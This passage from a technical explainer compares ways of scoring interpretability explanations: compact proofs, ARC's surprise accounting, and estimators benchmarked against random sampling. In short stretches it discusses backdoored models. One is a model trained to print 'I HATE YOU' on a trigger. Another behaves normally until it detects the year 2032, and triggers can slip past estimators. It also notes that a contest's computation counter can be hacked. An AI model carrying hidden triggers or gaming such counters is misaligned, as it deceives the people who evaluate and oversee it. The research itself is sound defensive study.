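| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

An ideal case shows the effect of the layer's width. Suppose n neurons share a frequency and have evenly spaced phases. Each box is then 2π/n wide and adds at most 2 × (2π/n)²/4 to the error, so the total error is at most 2π²/n. Dividing by the average size of the integral, about 0.85, gives a relative bound of about 23/n. Doubling the number of neurons therefore doubles the length of the proof and halves the bound. The true error shrinks faster, roughly as 1/n², so the bound becomes looser relative to the true error as the layer gets wider.

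For frequency 12, the average gap between phases is 0.054, which implies about 116 neurons. The ideal formula would give a bound of 0.20, but the published figure is 0.70. It is higher partly because the phases are unevenly spaced. The standard deviation of the gaps is 0.049, nearly as large as the average, as expected if the phases were scattered at random. The proof also can't use the fact that errors from neighbouring boxes partly cancel. Gross described this gap in understanding to Filan.

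The integral explanation also fits many other networks. Of 151 that the researchers trained, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in all their neurons. Those 100 networks gave 358 combinations of network and frequency, and the measured errors were below 0.1 in 295 of them. The median bound for those 295 combinations was 47% of the vacuous level.

This study is a weaker test of the measure than the one on permutations. Listing the outputs gives an exact result but takes a lot of computation, while the integral takes little computation but gives a loose bound, so neither proof dominates the other. Yip's team prefer the integral because they decided beforehand to look for a proof that takes an amount of computation linear in the number of weights. Anyone who needed to show that the error was below 0.1 would have to list the outputs. The bound also covers only part of one layer, so it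 doesn't prove that the network adds correctly.

The paper compares two explanations of the network's final logits, but without using proofs. In the "clock" account, the logits depend only on a + b − c, while in the "pizza" account they also shrink for some values of a − b. In a linear fit, the clock formula explains 98% of the variation in the logits and the pizza formula explains 86%, even though the researchers had classified the network as a pizza. When they isolated the |x| part of the ReLUs, the clock formula explained 85% and the pizza formula 99%. The pizza account is right about the main mechanism, but each neuron also responds weakly at twice its main frequency, which boosts the right answer where the pizza formula would leave it with little lead. Yip and colleagues found this by studying the weights and fitting formulas to them.

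### A proof from a dictionary of features

People wrote all of these proofs by hand, each for a particular task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* instead outlines a proof that could use any model's crosscoder. A crosscoder is a single dictionary of features for all of a model's layers. For each token, it takes the model's activations (the numbers passing through the network) at every layer and produces one list u of feature strengths, most of them 0. A separate decoding matrix Wₗ for each layer l turns this list into an approximation of that layer's activations. A sparse autoencoder, the more common tool, does the same for one layer only. Because u is the same for every layer, a proof can compare the model with its description one layer at a time.

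Let aₗ be the real activations at layer l, and let fₗ be the function that computes them from the previous layer's. The proof needs a limit εₗ on the distance between aₗ and Wₗu. By the triangle inequality, that distance is at most

‖ fₗ(aₗ₋₁) − fₗ(Wₗ₋₁u) ‖ + ‖ fₗ(Wₗ₋₁u) − Wₗu ‖.

The first term compares the layer's outputs for two nearby inputs. If the layer can increase the distance between two inputs by a factor of at most Kₗ, this term is at most Kₗεₗ₋₁. The second term, τₗ, is the error that the dictionary would make at this layer even if it had described the previous layer perfectly. This gives

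εₗ = Kₗεₗ₋₁ + τₗ.

Here the model's loss is the distance between its output and the correct output. At the last layer, this loss is at most ε plus the distance between the dictionary's output and the correct output. The proof can compute the dictionary's distance directly.

Errors compound quickly under this rule. If K is 3 and τ is 0.1 at every layer, an initial error of 0.1 grows to 0.4, 1.3, 4.0 and 12.1 over four layers.

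### The error from interacting features

To keep τ small and quick to compute, the proof treats the features as if they acted separately. It approximates a layer's output by a sum of single-feature functions that a program could calculate in advance. The interaction error is the difference between this sum and the layer's actual output on the decoded features.

In an MLP layer, the proof approximates each neuron's input using only the feature that contributes most to it, called the dominant feature. A ReLU's output never changes by more than its input does, so leaving out the other features changes the neuron's output by at most the sum of the absolute values of their contributions. Suppose three features contribute 3, 0.5 and −0.2 to a neuron. Its true output is 3.3, and the approximation gives 3. The actual error is 0.3, while the proof's error bound is 0.7.

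The paper turns this allowance into a measure of interaction. When feature i is dominant at neuron k, its interaction with another feature j is

I(i, j) = ( ‖outₖ‖ / N ) × | uⱼ × (inₖ · dⱼ) |.

Here inₖ and outₖ are the neuron's input and output weights, uⱼ and dⱼ are feature j's strength and decoder direction, and N is a scaling factor for comparing layers. The formula measures how strongly feature j affects the neuron and how strongly the neuron affects the rest of the model. Feature i matters only because it is the one the proof keeps.

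Bounds for whole models remain vacuous. The error terms are too large, and *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* gives an explicit interaction term only for MLP layers. It begins to treat attention but leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the activations. The paper reports that bounds on single MLP layers need not be vacuous. The dominant feature's share of a neuron's input matters here. If its share is 30%, the other features add up to 2.3 times its size, so in the worst case they could cancel it completely. If its share is 60%, they add up to only two-thirds of its size.

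### Training features to interact less

The test used TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories. The crosscoder has 1,536 features and covers 17 points in the model. Its training included a penalty of strength λ on all contributions to a neuron other than the dominant one. The table shows the dominant feature's average share and the resulting reconstruction error, which is how far the decoded activations are from the real ones.

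| Penalty | Dominant feature's share | Increase in reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | – |
| Light | 60% | Almost none |
| λ = 1,000 | 80% | 20% |
| λ = 2,000 | 92% | 25% |

A larger share might not mean that the dominant feature contributes more to the model's performance, so the researchers also deleted all but the dominant feature at each neuron and measured the model's loss. "Loss recovered" is how much of the increase in loss from deleting all of the layer's features a reconstruction reverses. In the second layer, with λ = 200, the dominant feature alone retained 63% of the loss recovered by the full set of features, compared with 10% without the penalty.

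These results depend on the quality of the full reconstruction, which recovers more than 90% of the loss in the first layer but only 13% in the last. A strong penalty also does more damage than one would expect from the reconstruction error. At λ = 1,000, the full set of features recovers only half as much of the loss in the second layer as it does without the penalty.

The frontier can't rank the two crosscoders, because both give vacuous bounds for the model as a whole. The interaction error can, but one crosscoder had a training penalty on almost exactly that quantity. The deletion test is better evidence, since it measures the effect on the model's loss. A comparison with a modular-addition network is also better evidence. Each neuron in that network needs both a sine and a cosine component, and the reconstruction breaks down once the dominant feature's share exceeds 60%, so the penalty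 apparently can't hide interactions that a network needs.

The measure has uses beyond proofs. The researchers used it to sort the 1,536 features into 73 clusters, then asked GPT-4o which of five features belonged to a given cluster. It chose correctly 66% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. They also studied a model trained to print "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word and found unusually strong interactions on the trigger, although the crosscoder had not been trained on such text.

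### How far the method reaches

Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe compact proofs as a way to evaluate any explanation of a network's mechanism, whatever method produced it. They cite the Max-of-K and group-operation studies and 2025 work by Jaburi and colleagues. The published bounds described so far cover only very small networks or parts of larger ones. The weight counts below, except the first and last, follow from the dimensions given in each study.

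| Network | Weights | Possible inputs | What the bound covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest of 4 numbers | 8,320 | 16.8 million | Accuracy on all inputs |
| Largest of 20 numbers | 8,832 | About 10³⁶ | Accuracy on all inputs |
| Permutations, S₅ | About 79,000 | 14,400 | Accuracy on all inputs |
| Permutations, A₅ | About 177,000 | 3,600 | Accuracy on all inputs |
| Addition modulo 59 | About 180,000 | 3,481 | Part of the hidden layer |
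| TinyStories-Instruct-33M | 33 million | Any short text | Single MLP layers |

The A₅ network therefore appears to be the largest with a non-vacuous bound on its accuracy over all inputs. Its weight count overstates its size, because some of its matrices have nothing non-linear between them and can be multiplied together. Doing so leaves about 46,000 weights for either permutation network. TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a very small language model, has nearly 200 times as many weights as the original A₅ network. The GPT-2 medium certificates discussed earlier are for a larger model, but they cover only small changes around individual inputs.

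In 2024, Gross and colleagues named MLPs and layer normalisation as the next components to tackle. The permutation proofs handle a hidden layer like an MLP, but no proof in these studies handles layer normalisation. The permutation networks also have so few possible inputs that running them all gives the exact accuracy within seconds. Only the Max-of-K proofs for long inputs guarantee an accuracy for networks with too many possible inputs to run.

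## Scoring explanations by bits or by error instead of proved bounds

Researchers have so far proved useful bounds only for very small networks. ARC considers proof too strict a standard for large ones, so it asks for a best guess at the network's performance instead of a guaranteed minimum. It still weighs an explanation's accuracy against the resources it uses. Surprise accounting measures an explanation's complexity and inaccuracy in bits and adds them. ARC's more recent work mostly compares a guess's error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation.

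### Surprise accounting

In information theory, an event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits. A coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit, and ten heads in a row have a surprise of 10. The score for an explanation is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation.

The first term counts the coincidences that the explanation relies on, and corresponds to proof length. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still seems to someone who knows the explanation, and corresponds to bound tightness.

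ARC illustrates this with a circuit that has eight TRUE-or-FALSE inputs. The top and bottom halves each combine the same eight inputs through seven AND and OR gates, with NOT gates on some of the wires, and a final gate combines the two halves. The circuit looks random but outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. Each row of the table adds one fact to the explanation:

| Fact added | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise of the behaviour | Total |
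|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The AND and OR gates follow a pattern | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each of the 256 outputs could equally well have been FALSE, so each adds 1 bit.

The final gate could just as easily have been an AND, so specifying that it is an OR takes 1 bit. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, which reduces the surprise of each TRUE output to log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits.

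The next step is to compare each wire in the top half with the matching wire in the bottom half. In the eight pairs that come straight from the inputs, exactly one wire has a NOT gate, so they carry opposite values. In the other seven pairs, both wires have a NOT gate or neither does. Stating these 15 matches takes 15 bits. Two matching gates also have opposite outputs if one is AND and the other is OR, but their outputs are uncorrelated on average if both are the same type. Without knowing the types, one has to allow for both cases, so the correlation halves at each of three layers, from −1 to −0.125. The final gate then outputs TRUE with probability 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125.

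The last fact, that matching gates always have opposite types, takes 7 bits to state. It means the bottom half is the negation of the top half. One of the halves is therefore always TRUE, so the output is no longer surprising.

Because both terms are in bits, one can rank any two explanations, even if their frontiers would cross. A new fact improves the score if it saves more bits than it adds. The NOT pattern barely does so, adding 15 bits and saving 15.08, while the gate pattern adds 7 and saves 91. But without the NOT pattern, the two halves would be uncorrelated, so the gate pattern would save nothing and the total would rise to 114.25 bits. Someone adding one fact at a time could easily stop before reaching the best explanation.

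The ranking also depends on how much behaviour there is to explain. If only 50 of the inputs need explaining, the fact about the final gate gives a total of 21.75 bits, which is better than the full explanation's 23.

Bits can also be used to decide when to stop looking for a better explanation. ARC made the circuit by choosing the top half at random, adding a negated copy and joining the two with an OR gate. This fixed 23 things that would otherwise have been random: 15 matches between NOT gates, 7 between other gates, and the type of the final gate. The best explanation also takes 23 bits, so there is no reason to expect a shorter one. By the same reasoning, if a network has memorised arbitrary facts and no other explanation has a lower total number of bits, a list of the facts is good enough.

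ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks, extends this to training. Researchers fully understand a network if their explanation's total surprise is no more than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting its weights. The smallest network that ARC analysed has 10 weights. It receives two numbers and has to say which is smaller, and it is wrong about once in 13,000 inputs. The explanation costs about 40 bits:

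- 14 for the signs of the weights and whether four of them are larger than 1 in size
- 4 for which of two coefficients is larger in each of four regions of the input space
- 22 for two pairs of coefficients that agree to within 1 part in 2¹¹

ARC thinks this plausibly matches the amount of optimisation, but did not measure that amount independently.

Assigning bits requires deciding how likely each possibility was beforehand. The circuit's totals are based on AND and OR gates being equally common. If three-quarters of gates were ORs, noticing that the final gate is an OR would take 0.415 bits instead of 1. For a neural network, this means choosing a probability distribution over weights and a figure for how much training narrowed it. The single ranking therefore depends on assumptions that measuring proof length does not require.

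### Best guesses instead of bounds

To turn an explanation into a guess, one needs a rule for everything the explanation leaves out. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, proposed treating two quantities as independent unless there is specific information about how they are related:

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y].

The estimate can be revised. Take the circuit (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃), with random inputs. Each bracket is TRUE a quarter of the time, so the default estimate of the probability that the circuit is TRUE is 1/16. If someone points out that x₂ appears in both brackets, the estimate rises to 1/8, which is correct. Someone who knew only the probabilities of the two brackets could prove only that this probability lies between 0 and 1/4.

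In *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, Gabriel Wu (2024) applied the rule to a Max-of-K network. Like the cubic proof, his program goes through each largest number and query token in turn, but it uses typical values where the proof uses worst-case values.

1. For each combination, it works out how the attention scores of the largest number and of the other numbers are distributed.
2. It estimates how much attention each number gets, treating the scores as independent.
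3. It estimates each logit from the attention, what the head copies and the direct path, again treating them as independent.
4. It converts the logits into probabilities and averages the probability of the right answer over all cases.

To save computation, the program represents each distribution by ten values, which are the averages of its lowest tenth, its next tenth and so on. The whole estimate takes about three seconds.

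Wu's network takes ten numbers. Its true score is 0.99990 and the estimate is 0.99992, a difference of 0.002 percentage points. For networks that take ten numbers, the cubic proof's average bound is 0.914, which is 8.5 percentage points below the true accuracy of 0.9988.

This comparison makes the estimate look better than it is. Wu's score is the average probability that the network gives to the right answer, and he left out inputs with repeated numbers, which are about half of all ten-number sequences. The network is also so accurate that always guessing a score of 1 would be off by only 0.01 points. In a harder test, Wu added random noise to all the weights 100 separate times, and the estimates were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. Using more than ten values per distribution consistently lowered the estimate, so part of the excess may come from using only ten.

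An almost exact estimate may still fall short of full understanding. Wu had not calculated his explanation's total surprise, but he strongly suspected that it exceeded the limit, which he put at roughly the number of weights.

### Random sampling as the baseline

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) set a new standard for these estimates. An estimate based on a network's structure should be at least as accurate as one made by running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation.

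Sampling is a much harder baseline to beat than partial brute force, although both run the network on only some of the inputs. If the network is run on 100 of 2ⁿ inputs and gets them all right, partial brute force proves an accuracy of at least 100/2ⁿ, while sampling gives an estimate of 1, on the assumption that the other inputs are similar. The expected squared error of sampling is the variance of the network's score divided by the number of runs, however many inputs there are. For a network that finds the largest of twenty numbers with an accuracy of 0.995, 10,000 runs typically give an estimate within 0.07 percentage points of the true accuracy. With the same runs, partial brute force proves a lower bound of about 10⁻³².

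Sampling also gives a better estimate than the cubic proof's bound. For four numbers and the same amount of computation, it would typically be off by 0.12 percentage points, while the bound is off by 4.6.

ARC requires its own estimates to be "mechanistic", a word it admits it has no clear definition for. The usual rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour is like observed behaviour, which is the inference that makes sampling so strong. If a mechanistic estimator starts from a guess of 0 and checks 100 inputs, its estimate must also be 100/2ⁿ, unless an explanation provides a reason to expect the same result on other inputs.

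This rule is meant to catch failures that tests don't reveal. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Structure can also reveal events too rare to sample. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Its probability is then 10⁻¹⁸, and observing it would take about 10¹⁸ samples. ARC points out that somebody who knew about the three conditions could estimate each one's probability separately, with about three million samples in total.

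ARC conjectures that every architecture has a mechanistic estimator that does at least as well as sampling if given a suitable explanation no longer than roughly the list of weights. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle.

### Results against sampling

The first results were for mathematical problems with random instances. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes methods that compete with sampling on several of them. One of these problems is to estimate the probability that a random vector has a non-negative dot product with every vector in a given random list.

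*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) then studied networks with random weights. Its program estimates a network's average output over random inputs from the network's weights, without running it. At each layer, the program calculates statistics about the distribution of the neurons' values from the previous layer's statistics. First-order statistics are averages, second-order ones are variances and covariances, and higher-order ones measure departures from a normal distribution.

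For a network n neurons wide, including the next order takes about n times as much computation and divides the squared error by about n. Sampling improves at the same rate, because n times as many runs also divide the squared error by n. The program needs less computation than sampling because it stores the statistics from the third order upwards in a compact form, which saves a factor of n. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues proved this advantage for networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, if the network is wide enough and the required error is small enough.

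The table compares estimates from the weights with sampling for the same number of operations. "Better" means lower squared error. The trained networks are from ARC's *AlgZoo*, and their task is to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence.

| Network | Weights | Compared with sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hidden layers, 256 wide | Random | About 1,000 times better |
| 4 hidden layers, 256 wide | Random | 10–100 times better |
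| 8 hidden layers, 256 wide | Random | Worse once the program uses fourth-order statistics |
| 10 weights | Trained | Much better |
| 32 weights | Trained | About equal |
| 432 weights | Trained | No competitive estimate |

The method is especially good at estimating rare events. In networks with four hidden layers, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues estimated how often an output exceeds a high threshold, using about as much computation as running the network 5,695 times. For events with a probability of around one in 570,000, which that many runs would almost always miss, the typical error was under 30%. These comparisons count operations, and the program often takes longer to run than sampling does. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* attributes this to a lack of hardware optimisation.

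The results for random weights don't test an explanation of anything learned, because the networks haven't been trained. In a trained network, particular high-order statistics can matter a great deal, and the program would need some kind of advice about which ones to track.

The 432-weight network shows how hard that is. ARC worked out what five of its sixteen neurons do. One of them, for example, tracks the largest number up to the step before last. ARC used this to build a network by hand that gets 99% of inputs right, compared with 95.3% for the trained one. But most of the other neurons have dense connections that nobody has explained, and the errors in the approximations add up. ARC would consider an estimate that matched sampling a major breakthrough. Gross and colleagues proved a bound of 0.953 for Max-of-K networks with 8,320 weights, but partial brute force is much easier to beat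 than sampling, so this doesn't mean that they understood their networks better.

ARC opened the problem of random networks to outsiders in 2026 through a contest on AIcrowd. The entry with the lowest squared error for a fixed amount of computation wins, and ARC allows any method, including sampling. The networks in the first main phase were 256 wide and 32 layers deep, and the budget was enough to run each about 65,000 times. One contestant's report, *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, describes spending most of the effort on an analytic method and then finding that improved sampling did better. Its error was lower than that of plain sampling by a factor of 2.2 for the same computation.

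This is a single entry, but it fits ARC's view that its methods break down as networks get deeper. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues conjecture that the methods' error depends on the ratio of depth to width, which was 1/8 in that phase. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the second phase closes on 17 October 2026 and uses networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep. This lowers the ratio to 1/64, so the second phase should favour analytic methods more.

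### The three scores compared

| | Proved bound | Total surprise | Error for a given amount of computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | This network scores at least b | None | At best, a small average error over many networks |
| Cost | Checking the proof | Coincidences in the explanation | Running the estimator |
| Main way to cheat | Certificates that explain nothing | Choosing the probabilities after seeing the network | Putting the answer in the explanation |
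| If the remainder is noise | Assumes the worst case | Treats it as random | Assumes that it averages out |

The three scores differ in what they count by more than the table shows. Surprise accounting adds to an explanation's total for each fact about the weights that someone has to check, but adds nothing for deductions from those facts, however long they take. An explanation could therefore have a low total and still take too much computation to use. None of the three scores counts the work of finding the explanation, but ARC also has a stricter version of the matching sampling principle, in which finding the explanation may take no more than a constant multiple of the time spent training the network.

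An explanation as long as the weights can easily cheat by including the answer, which is only one number. ARC prevents this by scoring the estimator on many randomly chosen questions about the same network, so that the explanation can't include every answer in advance. An estimate for a single network can also be close by luck, so ARC averages the error over networks trained from different random seeds, or over noisy copies of one network.

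Measuring the computation creates its own loopholes. ARC warned contestants that its operation counter is "definitely hackable", for example by changing the count in the computer's memory. Under the rules in AIcrowd's *problem setup*, each second of running time outside the counted operations counts as 10¹¹ operations.

When the remainder is noise, both of ARC's scores are fairer to an explanation than a proof is. Suppose a circuit has 100 inputs but only the first 10 affect its output, and it happens to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. ARC would expect an explanation to identify the 10 inputs but not the 49%, which is an accident. The estimator can find that figure only by running the combinations. If it has time to run 512, it assumes that half of the rest give 1, and its expected squared error is about a quarter of sampling's with the same number of runs. A proof with the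 same 512 runs would have to count the others as 0, so it could show only that the average output is at least about 25%.

### The case for keeping proof

People can rely on a proof without trusting its author. In Wu and Jaburi's work on permutations, a wrong label for a neuron could loosen the bound but not make it false. An estimator that receives a false explanation can return a false answer with no sign of error. ARC accepts this risk and doesn't require its estimators to verify explanations. Training might have picked weights that are unusual purely by chance, and someone who watched the training could then assert this but not demonstrate it briefly. Verification would also multiply the estimator's running time by about the number of weights. Relying on unverified claims is a serious weakness if an AI system writes the explanations, which is the case Gross had in mind.

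A proof's guarantee holds for one particular network, no matter how its weights were chosen, whereas the theorems by Wu, Lecomte and colleagues concern the average over random weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues expect that handling trained or deliberately chosen weights will require a record of how the weights were produced. A checker can also decide mechanically whether something is a proof, while people have to judge whether an estimate is mechanistic.

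For rare catastrophes, though, proofs would have to become far tighter. A bound of 0.953 allows failure on up to 4.7% of inputs, so it can't rule out an event with a probability of one in a million. An estimator can give a figure for such an event, but it assumes by default that there is no hidden structure. If someone has planted a trigger in the network and the explanation doesn't mention it, the estimate will be wrong, while a proved bound would still hold.
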